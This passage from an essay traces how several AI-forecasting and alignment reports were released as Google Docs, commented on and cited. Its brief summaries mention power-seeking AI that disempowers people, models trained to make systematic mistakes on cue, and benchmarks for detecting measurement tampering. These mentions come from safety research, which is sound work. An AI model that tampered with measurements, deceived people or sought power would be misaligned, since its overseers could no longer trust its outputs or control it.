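The last step shortens takeoff for two reasons. Simulations in which AGI is fairly easy to build can't also have an enormous gap, so the median gap falls from 10,000 times to about 2,000 times. In some simulations, AI research is also easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so research has already sped up when the measured takeoff period begins.

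The simulations gave a median date of 2043 for full automation. They also showed that, for a given difficulty of building AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and has longer to help with the research. Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three.

Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks, to take less than a year. A worked example in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) shows why. If 20,000 researchers take two years to double the quality of software, a doubling takes 40,000 years of work. Suppose that doubling software quality is 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, and so takes 4 million years of work. The computers used to train the AGI could then run 100 million copies of it as researchers.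 Dividing the work among them gives about two weeks for the next doubling, and Davidson put it at about a month. This assumes that the copies can work in parallel without waiting for experiments, which he acknowledged might not be true.

### What changed between January and June

Davidson announced the draft on 23 January 2023, and Open Philanthropy published the web version of the summaries on 27 June. Astral Codex Ten's review came out a week earlier and quoted the draft, so it preserves some of the original wording.

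| | Draft, from the release post or the review | Web version, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess for the gap | 10,000 times | 10,000 times |
| Range for the gap | 1 to 9 factors of ten (review) | 1 to 8 factors of ten |
| Davidson's 10 percent chance | Takeoff under 3 months | Takeoff under 0.3 years |
| Davidson's median | 3 years | 3 years |
| Davidson's 80 percent chance | Takeoff under 10 years | Takeoff under 10 years |
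| AGI to superintelligence | "1 - 12 months" (review); less than a year (release post) | Less than a year |

The main forecast didn't change. The clearest edit is to the time from AGI to superintelligence. It removed the lower limit of one month, which brought the summary into line with the January post, and left the rest of the sentence as Astral Codex Ten had quoted it. It is less certain that the range for the gap was edited, because Scott Alexander was paraphrasing and may have taken the nine from Davidson's upper limit.

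The web version doesn't list any changes. The only note about its status is a later one in which Coefficient Giving warns that the page dates from when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy and that some content may be outdated.

Differences between the parts of the report are more likely to confuse readers than differences between its two releases. The web summary estimates that unlimited AGI with no extra machines or buildings would raise world output about sixfold. Part 1, the *Takeoff speeds report*, which was still a Google Doc in October 2025, gives about fourfold in a footnote. The web summary is also inconsistent about where the slowest tenth of simulations begins, giving about 11 years in the text and 12.5 in the tables. These figures seem to come from different runs of the model, though Davidson may have rounded or redefined something.

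Epoch AI wrote the model's code, ran the simulations and built an online "playground" where readers can enter their own assumptions, according to *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a development copy of the model's website, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045, compared with 2.9 years and 2043 in the web summary. The two sets of results evidently come from runs with different settings, but because the development copy is undated, there is no way to know which set is newer.

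The Google Docs stayed online after the web page came out. Part 0, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, was still available as a Google Doc in July 2024. Part 1 now links to the web summary instead, so Davidson or a colleague must have edited at least that line after the January release.

### The criticism Davidson accepted

Benjamin Hilton, who had skimmed the report, posted a list of doubts about it on the Effective Altruism Forum the day it was released. Davidson replied about two hours later and conceded several of them. He called it "a significant weakness" that the model assumed investment would rise without working out whether companies would find it profitable. If AI firms couldn't capture enough of the value they created, they might never raise the money for training runs costing much more than $5 billion, and takeoff would be slower. He also agreed that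 leaving out the cost of data was a significant limitation, and that it was unrealistic to assume workers would move immediately to new tasks when AI took over their old ones.

The web version lists all three points as limitations. Hilton had referred to a limitations section in the draft, so Davidson may have listed them before anyone complained.

Hilton thought there was little evidence for the growth models behind the forecast. Davidson, who conceded other points, replied that the models fitted the data better than the alternatives, and that simply extending past trends would miss the effect of a sudden rise in research spending. Davidson had used a wide range of values to allow for the possibility that the historical pattern would break down.

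Other readers thought the forecast was too slow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who called the model the best in the world for now, cut the training requirement to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, reduced the gap to a factor of 100 and doubled the returns to software research, which moved full automation to mid-2028. Davidson had followed Cotra in assuming slower software progress than most measurements suggested, and he acknowledges in the web version that assuming faster progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years. The web version also includes a second set of simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, which gives a median takeoff of 1.7 years and full automation around 2034.

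Scott Alexander raised a different worry on Astral Codex Ten, that a model with sixteen main parameters and about fifty others gives its author many chances to reconsider an input whenever the answer looks odd, and 2043 was close to what people in the field already expected. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, because it had no popular figure to match. He also found it hard to stop AI research from accelerating sharply in the playground without choosing values that seemed out of line with real economies. The acceleration therefore seems more robust than any particular date, although both depend on the assumption that more effective compute reliably produces more capable AI.

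Criticism continued after the web version came out. Trent Kannegieter gave Davidson a long review with five arguments for later dates, and posted it on LessWrong with Davidson's encouragement.

### An earlier report that went to the web first

Two years earlier, Davidson had released another forecast, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), in the conventional way. In it, Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort had gone into it, and that no one had succeeded.

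The simplest version treats each year since 1956, when AI research began in earnest, as a failed attempt. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in N, then after n years of failure the chance of success within the next m years is:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

A standard rule from probability theory sets N at 2, which implies a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Davidson thought the first-year figure was absurd and preferred an N of around 300, which lowers the chance for 2020 to 2036 to about 4 percent. He then counted growth in the number of researchers and in computing power as further attempts, and arrived at a central estimate of 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

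Open Philanthropy published the full report on its website on 25 March 2021. Davidson announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, which linked to the website.

The report's third part also exists as a Google Doc. Its title, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines - external/public draft 1*, suggests that Davidson wrote it before the web version and meant to show it to people outside Open Philanthropy. Outsiders may have had the link before March 2021, but the forum announcement linked to the finished web page. Carlsmith's report, also from Open Philanthropy, came out as a Google Doc in April 2021.

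## Why authors chose shared documents, and what became of comments in the margin

Open Philanthropy could publish long reports on its own website, so Cotra and Carlsmith didn't have to use Google Docs. They gave some of their reasons when they released their drafts, while ARC said only that its report was available "as a google document". Other explanations come from onlookers, many of whom were discussing private drafts.

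| Possible reason | What the authors said | What observers said |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on particular lines | Cotra and Carlsmith asked for feedback, but not specifically for margin comments | LessWrong users named this as an advantage of private drafts |
| Continuous revision | Cotra wrote that many numbers weren't settled | Raemon named it as an advantage of private drafts |
| Speed | Cotra wrote that a more official release could take a long time | A commenter described Open Philanthropy's slow review before publication |
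| Keeping a personal view apart from the institution's | Cotra and Carlsmith both did this | Yudkowsky doubted that the distinction meant much |
| Limiting spread | Cotra asked readers for restraint and later explained why | Raemon guessed that an awkward format helped |
| Avoiding formatting work | Neither Cotra nor Carlsmith mentioned it | There is only indirect evidence, from the work that later versions took |

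### Speed, disclaimers and caution

Cotra had written most of the draft before July 2020, and by the September release she had received feedback that she hadn't fully incorporated. To publish formally, she would have had to either finish incorporating it first or publish numbers she already expected to change.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one person recalled that Open Philanthropy's investigations of this kind took more than a year and ended with a time-consuming "last mile" of expert review before publication. The commenter gave Carlsmith's report as an example. But Aschenbrenner dated his review of that report 10 August 2021, four months after the Google Doc came out, and the instructions to reviewers mention improving "the next version of the report". The public could therefore read Carlsmith's draft while experts were still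 reviewing it.

Carlsmith's release post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, separates his personal views from Open Philanthropy's, and Cotra's cover note has a similar disclaimer. Yudkowsky doubted that such disclaimers described how the organisation worked. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports were representative of its view, and that his institute should expect it to base funding decisions on roughly those premises.

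The replies were divided. One commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that the organisation's view around 2020, if it had to have a single one, would have been roughly 30 years to powerful AI and a 10 percent chance of ruin. Another had found Carlsmith's paper silly and thought that most people making grants on AI risk there put the risk higher than Carlsmith did. Open Philanthropy's own forecasts also differed. Davidson's first report pointed to later dates than Cotra's, and his takeoff report pointed to earlier ones.

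The disclaimers seem to have been accurate, since the staff disagreed and had no shared position for a report to express. But they couldn't stop applicants for funding from treating a report as a guide to what the funder believed. Open Philanthropy apparently worried about this, because the first commenter remembered a staff member refusing to share a belief with grantees in case they adapted their work to it. A Google Doc may have helped slightly to separate a report from the funder's views by not looking like an official publication, but most of the separation came from the disclaimer, which would have worked just as well on a web page.

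Cotra had a second reason for limiting the draft's spread, which the cover note didn't mention. A reader later asked whether she was reluctant to publish this kind of work broadly, and whether drawing attention to it might encourage people to build more capable AI unsafely. Cotra wasn't convinced that this risk outweighed the benefits of helping people know what to expect and finding out whether the forecast was wrong. But some people in the field whom she had consulted, not including her manager or Open Philanthropy as an institution, were more worried. She respected their judgement, so she posted the draft on LessWrong and avoided doing anything that might spread it much further.

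If unsettled numbers were the only problem, Cotra could have finished them and then published normally. But a more polished and convincing report could have been worse if the concern was that forecasts of powerful AI might encourage people to build it.

The argument from formatting is weaker. ARC's report has 114 footnotes and commissioned-looking illustrations, which Christiano and colleagues credit to María Gutiérrez-Rojas, so they clearly didn't choose a Google Doc to avoid effort on presentation. The format did save the work of converting the text for somewhere else. Carlsmith's arXiv version, for example, needed a full reference list in place of many of the links.

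Polishing can also stop a document from coming out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted for years to release a draft that Yudkowsky had written in 2017, but its staff repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with. They eventually released the draft almost unedited, with reminders of its age.

### Wei Dai's question about private drafts

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in discussions of AI alignment, started the fullest debate about Google Docs with a question on LessWrong. Dai had noticed that private drafts on AI safety often attracted about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the AI Alignment Forum, some of them from people who almost never wrote on public forums. Some comments only pointed out typos, but many were substantial. A comment never reached the public if the author disagreed with it or had no room for it. Dai preferred to comment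 in public for that reason, and asked why other people seemed to prefer commenting in private.

A user called ESRogs suggested that people prefer shared documents because they don't want their off-the-cuff thoughts on the record, especially if they represent an organisation, and because they like attaching comments to specific lines. Another user added that an invitation makes people feel that the author has asked for their help in particular.

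Raemon, answering for the team that runs LessWrong, thought secrecy was only part of the reason for using private documents. If someone makes a half-formed remark in public, critics may attack a minor detail and miss the point. The person then has to defend that detail or appear to ignore an objection. In a private document, the author can invite only people who want the same kind of conversation.

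Raemon also thought Google Docs was a better tool than most forum software. Each comment has a fixed place on the page, which helps people keep track of several discussions at once. Authors can revise the text as they go through the comments, so they produce a second draft almost without deciding to. On a blog, the author has to set aside time to turn the comments into a new draft, and revising feels slightly odd because the post already seems final.

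For Lukas Gloor, the main difference between commenting in a shared document and on a public forum was time. A comment polished enough for a forum took Gloor three to five times as long to write, which often made commenting seem not worth it. For example, people who know Gloor would understand that a comment about how AI systems might cause harm through some complicated series of actions was only an illustration. In public, Gloor would want to add qualifications so that strangers didn't mistake it for a confident prediction.

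Thrasymachus defended private drafts from the author's point of view. An author usually knows who can improve a piece, and the average quality of feedback would probably fall if everyone could comment. An author who sends somebody a draft also implicitly promises to take their criticism seriously, but doesn't have to answer every comment on a public post. And a few colleagues can catch an embarrassing mistake before the piece is published.

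Thrasymachus thought this was good for readers as well. A small group would refine early work with little effort, and by publishing the result, the author would stake their reputation on its being worth reading. Debate could then become more adversarial, which would help if the small group had become an echo chamber.

### Were the comments really wasted?

Thrasymachus didn't consider lost comments the biggest problem, arguing that commenters could adapt their private remarks into public ones and stop helping an author who kept ignoring them. Another participant answered that people don't repost their comments, and that asking them to wouldn't change their incentives. Gloor's experience supports this reply, since Gloor wrote the comment only because it didn't need polishing, and reposting it would mean polishing it.

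Thrasymachus worried more that some people who could give or use good feedback would never get into the right network. The remedy was for insiders to watch for good public comments and invite the people who wrote them.

Dai found that this system made private documents more stressful than public forums. A poor comment might end the invitations, and Dai would then miss arguments that were published much later or never. Dai had already nearly missed a couple of important unpublished drafts, and got access only after hearing about them by accident and asking. Dai also felt pressure to make a good first impression on the other commenters, some of whom never wrote in public.

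Rohin Shah had felt the same, though not strongly or often. Raemon found private documents comfortable among friends, but expected to feel as Dai did in a group of strangers or people of higher standing. So privacy can encourage or discourage comments, depending on how secure a person feels in the group.

Another user, Evan R. Murphy, suggested that Google could let people hide their comments from everyone except the author, or hide their names from the other commenters. Either might reduce the stress, but hiding comments would make Dai's original problem worse, because even fewer people would see them.

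### What changes when anyone can open the file

Most of these advantages depend on the author choosing who can read the draft. Once the link is on a forum, the author can't choose the critics, commenters can't count on their remarks staying private, and colleagues can't catch a mistake before the public sees it. Commenters also have less reason to expect a reply when the author doesn't know who is reading.

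A public document may even be a worse place than a forum for strangers to argue. Oliver Habryka, who also worked on LessWrong, argued in the debate that conversations become less collaborative as the audience grows, because they tend to sink to the level of trust between the two participants who trust each other least. He saw LessWrong's voting system as a partial remedy, since it gives trusted users more weight without shutting out newcomers. Google Docs has no similar system, so careless and expert comments look much the same in the margin.

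An author can still keep two of the advantages, revising the text at the same address and letting readers comment on particular lines. But Cotra and Carlsmith both wrote that they had made their drafts "viewable", which suggests that the public could read the files but not add comments. This would also explain why readers of Cotra's draft referred to passages by page number on LessWrong instead of commenting beside them. "Viewable" might only have meant that the link worked, though.

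Easy commenting may explain why these authors wrote in Google Docs, but not why they released their reports there. Carlsmith had already received private input from 22 people before releasing his report. Leaving it in the same file kept it easy to revise and avoided the work of moving it.

### What became of the comments

Few of the private comments on the five reports are visible today. Carlsmith thanks Ben Garfinkel "for discussion" in a footnote to his report that explains what he means by "more intelligent than humans". The footnote shows where a conversation affected the text, but not what Garfinkel objected to or whether Carlsmith accepted all of it.

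ARC's report thanks four people for discussions and comments. A copy from May 2026 contains the authors' footnotes but no comments from readers. The authors may have resolved the comments or started from a clean copy, or the comments may have been lost in copying, since some ways of copying a Google Doc leave them out. ARC directed public discussion to the forums, where it answered questions throughout December 2021.

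Open Philanthropy asked Carlsmith's reviewers to write some of their comments in separate, labelled copies of *Alignment report reviewer questions* instead of in the report's margin. One completed copy contains an exchange that matters for estimating the probability of disempowerment, but that a reader of the main document can miss. The reviewer found it hard to picture what "permanent disempowerment" would look like. Carlsmith replied that he was mostly imagining cases where AI systems kill, imprison or persecute people, but also cases where people simply lose the resources and opportunities to pursue their goals. He added that a world that people had voluntarily traded their way into, though most wouldn't have wanted it on reflection, was an edge case for his definition.

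Publishing Soares's criticisms was more complicated. He gave permission, and *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* contains a lightly edited version with Carlsmith's replies in the text. Soares had also written some quick answers to those replies but didn't want to tidy them up, so his colleague Rob Bensinger added summaries of a few, which are all that survives of the answers.

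The most complete example comes from a shorter piece Cotra drafted in early 2021 about testing alignment methods on models that outperform people at narrow tasks. Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, who both worked at MIRI, commented on the draft over three days in March. Bensinger then copied their comments and Cotra's replies into a public post, placing each exchange under the passage it discussed.

Readers can see why some sentences changed. Cotra had written that Go didn't really pose an alignment problem, because winning and losing provide a perfect training signal. Yudkowsky pointed out that a system trained on a perfect signal could still end up with goals of its own. Cotra added a warning about this problem and narrowed the original claim to the choice of training signal. Cotra had also written that most MIRI researchers probably considered this kind of work very unpromising or harmful.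 Yudkowsky thought this was unfair, and later endorsed a new description of his position as "cautious relative optimism".

The post also preserves arguments that led to no change. For example, Yudkowsky and Cotra disagreed about whether it was pessimistic to assume that a model would learn the wrong lesson whenever its training data allowed several. Cotra said the comments probably weren't the place to settle it. Dai had worried about losing exchanges like this, which don't improve the final text but show readers where two informed people disagree.

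Private comments can also be hard to find later. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the rapid development of AI, went through dozens of revisions as a private Google Doc, with comments from dozens or perhaps hundreds of people. After its release, a critic called titotal published a detailed attack on its accompanying forecasting model, arguing among other things that the results barely depended on the starting conditions. Someone asked Habryka, who had seen the drafts, whether the reviewers had noticed this. He didn't know, and said he would have to search all the comments in about ten versions of the document.

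One of the scenario's authors answered that nobody had raised titotal's criticisms, but also thought that almost none of the reviewers had looked at the forecasting model, which had received about 5 percent as much work as the scenario. The reviewers might have found the problems if they had read it, so the case is a weaker argument for public review than it first seems. It does show that a large number of private comments doesn't mean anyone has checked a particular part, and outsiders can't see which parts the reviewers skipped.

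### The case for talking in public

Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued in *Why I Prefer Public Conversations* (2012) that people should hold discussions in public unless the subject is sensitive. Tomasik listed the advantages in rough order of importance. Strangers can find a public conversation through a search engine. More than half of the people who answered a question about how they found Felicifia, a philosophy forum, said they found it through Google. Participants can also link to an old discussion without asking permission, instead of explaining everything again, and they can search for a half-remembered detail.

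Tomasik next argued that strangers may give the most useful feedback, because an author is least likely to have heard their ideas. Finally, he argued that a public page lasts as long as its site does, or longer if the Internet Archive saves a copy. He added, "mostly for fun" but 5 percent seriously, that a future AGI might read the whole internet to learn about ethics.

Forum threads are much better than margin comments in a link-shared report at drawing in strangers, showing up in searches and preserving the discussion. Strangers can comment on the report if the author lets them, but the usual link setting doesn't put the file in search results, and a saved copy may not include the comments. Cotra's readers argued under the release post, so they got unexpected objections and a searchable record of the answers.

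Tomasik acknowledged that publishing a piece takes readers' time away from other work. A rough piece may be better left unread if it repeats good introductions. But he thought people should be less hesitant to publish new ideas, because readers can decide what deserves more attention. This partly answers Thrasymachus, who wanted authors to refine their work before asking the public to read it. It doesn't help someone like Gloor, whose problem was the effort of writing for the public.

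### What Google Docs left unsolved

Steve Newman and two friends built Writely, the web application that became Google Docs. They wanted to "solve collaboration", but Newman thinks they managed only the first step. In 2005, people working together on a document emailed Word files back and forth and lost track of which was the latest. Writely gave them one shared copy but did nothing to organise the conversation around it.

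Newman gives the example of four people planning a project. One of them sends out a draft, which starts a long email discussion of an alternative. Someone suggests a third option, but everyone forgets it when an unrelated reply arrives immediately afterwards. Meanwhile, others have commented in the document. Soon several discussions are going on in different places and the document is out of date.

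Google added margin comments after Newman left, and he thinks they help only up to a point. A long discussion is hard to read in a small box. Somebody should update the main text before closing a comment, but people often don't bother because it takes work, and a document full of open comments looks abandoned.

Newman attributes this to documents being arranged by subject, while conversations move from one remark to the next. Somebody has to keep transferring the results of the conversation to the document. This person, whom Newman calls the "project hero", also follows up unanswered questions, notices misunderstandings and makes sure good ideas don't get lost, which is an enormous amount of work. Wikipedia's volunteers share this work for established facts, but Newman thinks hardly anyone does it for public arguments about the future of AI.

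This complicates Dai's worry, because public comments can also be hard to use. Anyone can still read the exchanges under Cotra's release post, but they are in chronological order, and readers of the report have to find the thread and match each comment to its passage. Bensinger did that matching for the MIRI comments on Cotra's shorter piece, and Carlsmith did something similar by collecting and answering the reviews he received. Both sets of comments began in private, and this work made them useful to the public.

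Raemon wanted a button that would publish a finished document together with all its comments. The button would save a lot of copying but remove some of the reasons for commenting in private. Commenters who knew an author might press it would have to write as carefully as they do on a forum, unless they could approve or edit their comments first, as Soares did. Even then, some would refuse, as the economist who reviewed Carlsmith's report did.

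## How later papers cite these reports

When a report is released as a Google Doc and announced in a forum post, researchers citing it have to choose from at least two addresses, and often two titles. For a journal article, they can copy the title, journal, year and DOI from the first page.

Twelve arXiv papers from June 2022 to June 2026 contain 13 bibliography entries for three of the reports: five for the biological anchors draft, five for ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and three for Carlsmith's report. The entries are only a sample, so they show how citations can differ but not how common each form is.

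### Thirteen entries

Five papers cite ARC's report in five different ways, although it is a single document with a date, three authors and an organisation at the top. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) has the fullest entry, with the subtitle, the publisher, the month and the address of the Google Doc. Friedl and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorem, link to the same document but name no publisher. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) leaves out the subtitle and dates the report 2022, although ARC released it in December 2021.

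The other two papers give no web address. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) puts "Arc's first technical report" before the title and gives the AI Alignment Forum as the place of publication. *Rift* (2026), a paper on detecting deception in language models, describes the work as an ARC technical report. Both papers list Xu before Cotra, the reverse of the order in the other three.

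Cotra's draft appears under four different titles in five reference-list entries. Carlsmith and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) use the title of the release post and link to that post. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the title of the document series and link to a Google Doc, so the link can lead to only one of the four documents that make up the main text.

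*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) combines the two approaches, citing the series title and the address of the release post. It dates the draft July 2020, two months before Cotra posted it. Cotra had written most of the text by then, so the date may come from the documents. A footnote in the essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) gives another title, "2020 Draft Report on Biological Anchors".

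The three entries for Carlsmith's report give the same title and arXiv number. Ngo and colleagues and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) date it 2022. Carlsmith's later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), dates it 2021, the year of the Google Doc, but links to the arXiv version, which didn't appear until June 2022.

| Report | Cited in | Title used | Publisher or address | Access date |
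|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Carlsmith | Draft report on AI timelines | AI Alignment Forum post | 29 April 2022 |
| Biological anchors | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | Draft report on AI timelines | AI Alignment Forum post | – |
| Biological anchors | Ngo and colleagues | Forecasting TAI with biological anchors | Google Doc | – |
| Biological anchors | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors | LessWrong post | 2 March 2026 |
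| Biological anchors | *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* | 2020 Draft Report on Biological Anchors | No printed address | – |
| ELK | Mallen and colleagues | Eliciting latent knowledge: How to tell if your eyes deceive you | ARC; Google Doc | – |
| ELK | Friedl and colleagues | Eliciting latent knowledge: How to tell if your eyes deceive you | Google Doc | – |
| ELK | Burns and colleagues | Eliciting latent knowledge | ARC; Google Doc | – |
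| ELK | Roger and colleagues | Arc's first technical report: Eliciting latent knowledge | AI Alignment Forum, no address | – |
| ELK | *Rift* | Eliciting latent knowledge | ARC, no address | – |
| Power-seeking AI | Ngo and colleagues | Is power-seeking AI an existential risk? | arXiv | – |
| Power-seeking AI | *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* | Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk? | arXiv | – |
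| Power-seeking AI | *Scheming AIs* | Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk? | arXiv | – |

Only two entries give an access date, and both link to Cotra's release post, so the date shows when someone viewed the announcement, not necessarily when they read the draft. None of the four entries that link to a Google Doc gives an access date, although one would be most useful there.

No entry names a version either, even for arXiv papers, where doing so would add only two characters. Readers can often work out the arXiv version from the date of the citing paper. Carlsmith's second version dates from August 2024, so a paper from October 2023 must have used the first. This is harder when the citing paper is the one by Ngo and colleagues, because they have revised it since 2022 and it now cites work from 2024. The citing paper's date doesn't help with a Google Doc, because outsiders can't see what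 the document contained on that date.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lists Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power just before Cotra's draft. Open Philanthropy had published Carlsmith's report on its website about a month before the draft appeared. Carlsmith's entry gives the publisher, the address of the report itself and an exact date, 14 August 2020. Cotra's gives only a year, a forum address and the label "technical report", because the draft came with fewer publication details to copy. It has no access date, although the list includes them for several other web pages.

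Citing files hosted by Google wasn't unusual in this literature. Ngo and colleagues also cite Ngo's *AGI Safety From First Principles* as a Google Drive file, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* cites two public Google spreadsheets that list examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

### How one draft became several works

Cotra's draft has several titles and, as a result, several records in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography. One record lists the draft under its forum title, as a LessWrong post of 18 September 2020, and uses the text of the release post as its abstract. Another lists the document series under the series title. The bibliography also has separate records for Part 4 and for *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors. Part 1*.

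Each record is defensible, since the post and the documents are separate texts, but someone who finds one record may not realise that the others belong to the same draft. The series and Part 1 share an AI-generated abstract that summarises the whole forecast, so someone could download Part 1 expecting all four parts and get only the first.

Part 4 has a different AI-generated abstract, which wrongly describes Cotra's anchors as based on the idea that energy supply and brain structure limit how much an organism can compute.

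For Carlsmith's report, the bibliography lists the forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, so a reader who searched for the title used in the three arXiv papers wouldn't find that record. It lists ARC's report under its usual title, with Christiano and colleagues as authors and 2021 as the year.

Software could fix some of these splits by comparing addresses. The three entries that link to ARC's Google Doc have different titles and dates, but their addresses contain the same long code. The LessWrong and Alignment Forum addresses of Cotra's post also share a code. The Google Doc that Ngo and colleagues cite for the same draft has a different code, so a program would have to match it by author and year only, or open the post and follow its links.

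### Finding the passage

A citation can identify the right document without showing where in it to look. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes two figures from Cotra's draft, a median date of 2052 and a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. It cites them only as "Cotra (2020)", so a reader may have to search 169 pages to find them.

Page numbers would be as unreliable in a later paper's citation as they were in the forum comments on the draft. Citing "Part 4" would be safer, and would point readers to the document with the timeline estimates. That citation would fail only if Cotra merged or reordered the parts, but readers would still have to search the whole document.

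Google Docs can produce a more exact link that opens a document at a particular heading, but none of the four Google Doc addresses in the sample is of this kind. If the author deletes the heading, the link still opens the document but no longer goes to the passage. It is worse if the author keeps the heading and rewrites the paragraph under it, because the link still works but takes the reader to text the citing author never saw.

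Authors sometimes number their own arguments, which helps later papers cite them. In an appendix, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* matches its own claims to Carlsmith's six premises by number. These numbers work in both the Google Doc and the arXiv paper, whereas page numbers might not. The references would be wrong if Carlsmith renumbered the premises, and they could already confuse someone who turned to his alternative version, which has only three. The review avoids this by printing the premises next to their numbers.

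Friedl and colleagues quote ARC's definition of ELK without giving a page or section. They replaced a word in the middle with "[learning]", so searching the document for the whole quotation finds nothing. A reader has to search for an unaltered piece of it, such as "report what it knows".

If ARC rewrote that sentence, even this search would fail. But readers would then know that the text might have changed, and they could still find the old wording in the paper by Friedl and colleagues. With an outdated page number, readers would have no such warning, because they would still find some text on page 34.

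Unusual terms also help readers find the cited passage. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) still uses ARC's terms "direct translator" and "human simulator", and searching ARC's report for either one quickly leads to an explanation. Cotra's report is harder to cite precisely because people mostly borrow its numbers rather than ideas with unusual names, and a search for "2052" stops working if somebody changes that number.

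The risk also depends on the claim being cited. Ngo and colleagues link directly to one of Cotra's Google Docs, but only to support the conclusion that AI will probably transform the world within several decades. Cotra could revise most of the inputs without affecting that conclusion, so the direct link is less risky than it looks. Cotra's estimate of a 15 percent chance by 2036 is more fragile, because adjusting a single weight could change it.

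### Citation counts and the arXiv version

Citation counts would be hard to interpret as a measure of these reports' relative influence. An index that matched entries by title could easily combine the three entries for Carlsmith's report, which share a title, but it would have to treat four titles as one work to do the same for Cotra's draft. If it didn't, each record would undercount the draft's citations, and Carlsmith's report could appear more influential just because its title is consistent.

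Citation indexes such as Semantic Scholar cover some work published outside journals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, for example, cites the Semantic Scholar record of David Roodman's 2020 report on long-run economic growth. A similar record for Cotra's draft might not include citations that use the draft's other titles.

All three papers that cite Carlsmith's report link to arXiv. They all appeared after June 2022, when the arXiv version already existed, so they can't show whether it drew citations away from the Google Doc. Answering that would also require papers from the roughly 14 months when the Google Doc was the only version.

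The best available evidence is the reference list by Ngo and colleagues, which cites Cotra's draft as a Google Doc but gives the arXiv number for Carlsmith's report. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith also gives the arXiv address for his report, though he dates it to the year of the Google Doc. The arXiv version of Carlsmith's report therefore probably attracted most of its later citations, although two reference lists are weak evidence.

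### Cited widely but loosely

Researchers cited these reports even though they were first released as shared Google Docs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls Cotra's framework the most influential of the models that forecast AI from computing power, almost six years after the draft came out. Technical papers describe experiments designed around ARC's report.

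Roger and colleagues cite ARC's report without a web address and describe their work as "heavily influenced" by it. They built four datasets for testing whether a method can tell a good outcome from one where something has tampered with the measurements. One dataset, "Diamond in a vault", is named after ARC's example. Four methods beat simple baselines on that dataset, but none did on the most realistic one, which is about whether code is correct.

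Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes when a question mentioned Bob, but not when it mentioned Alice. They then tried to read the right answers from the models' internal activity using simple classifiers called probes. They trained the probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested them on hard ones that mentioned Bob. The best probe recovered 75 percent of the gap between what the models' internal activity revealed for Bob and for Alice.

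But these researchers hardly needed a good reference. Roger and colleagues thank Christiano, Cotra and Xu, who wrote the report, for feedback, so they could ask them what it meant. They also cite ARC's post about the results of its prize contest, and Mallen and colleagues cite one of the contest entries. A vague reference caused little trouble for people who already followed the forums and knew where to look, but it is a bigger problem for someone who finds the report in a reference list and knows nothing else about it.

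Two later papers cite Cotra's forecast imprecisely. In her draft, 2052 was the median date by which the training run would be affordable, and 2050 was the rounded forecast for transformative AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives 2052 as the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives "around 2050" as the forecast for AGI, though elsewhere it distinguishes AGI from transformative AI. A reader who compared the two papers might think that one had misquoted the draft, or that Cotra had revised it in between.

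*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* credits the framework, including the link between training computation and the length of tasks, to both Carlsmith and Cotra, but Carlsmith supplied only the estimate of the brain's computing power. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* gives the range of Cotra's estimates as about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. The lower figure matches Cotra's unadjusted estimate for a human lifetime, but it could also be the bottom of one of the distributions, and the footnote doesn't cite a specific part or page.

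Researchers make mistakes like these with journal articles too, and a formal version of Cotra's draft wouldn't have prevented all of them. But it would have made them easier to catch, because readers could have checked the same text the citing author used.

All of these papers cite or discuss at least one of the reports, so they can't rule out that the format reduced the reports' influence. Someone who never found Cotra's draft, or didn't want to cite an unfinished Google Doc, would have left no citation to count. The format probably made little difference to alignment researchers, who would have heard about the reports anyway. But it may well have lost the reports some readers among economists and policy researchers, who don't read LessWrong and search for papers in databases.

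## Whether the documents can still be read, and how they can be preserved

The links to these reports in reference lists probably still work in most cases, but for two of the five reports, the Google Docs are the only official version.

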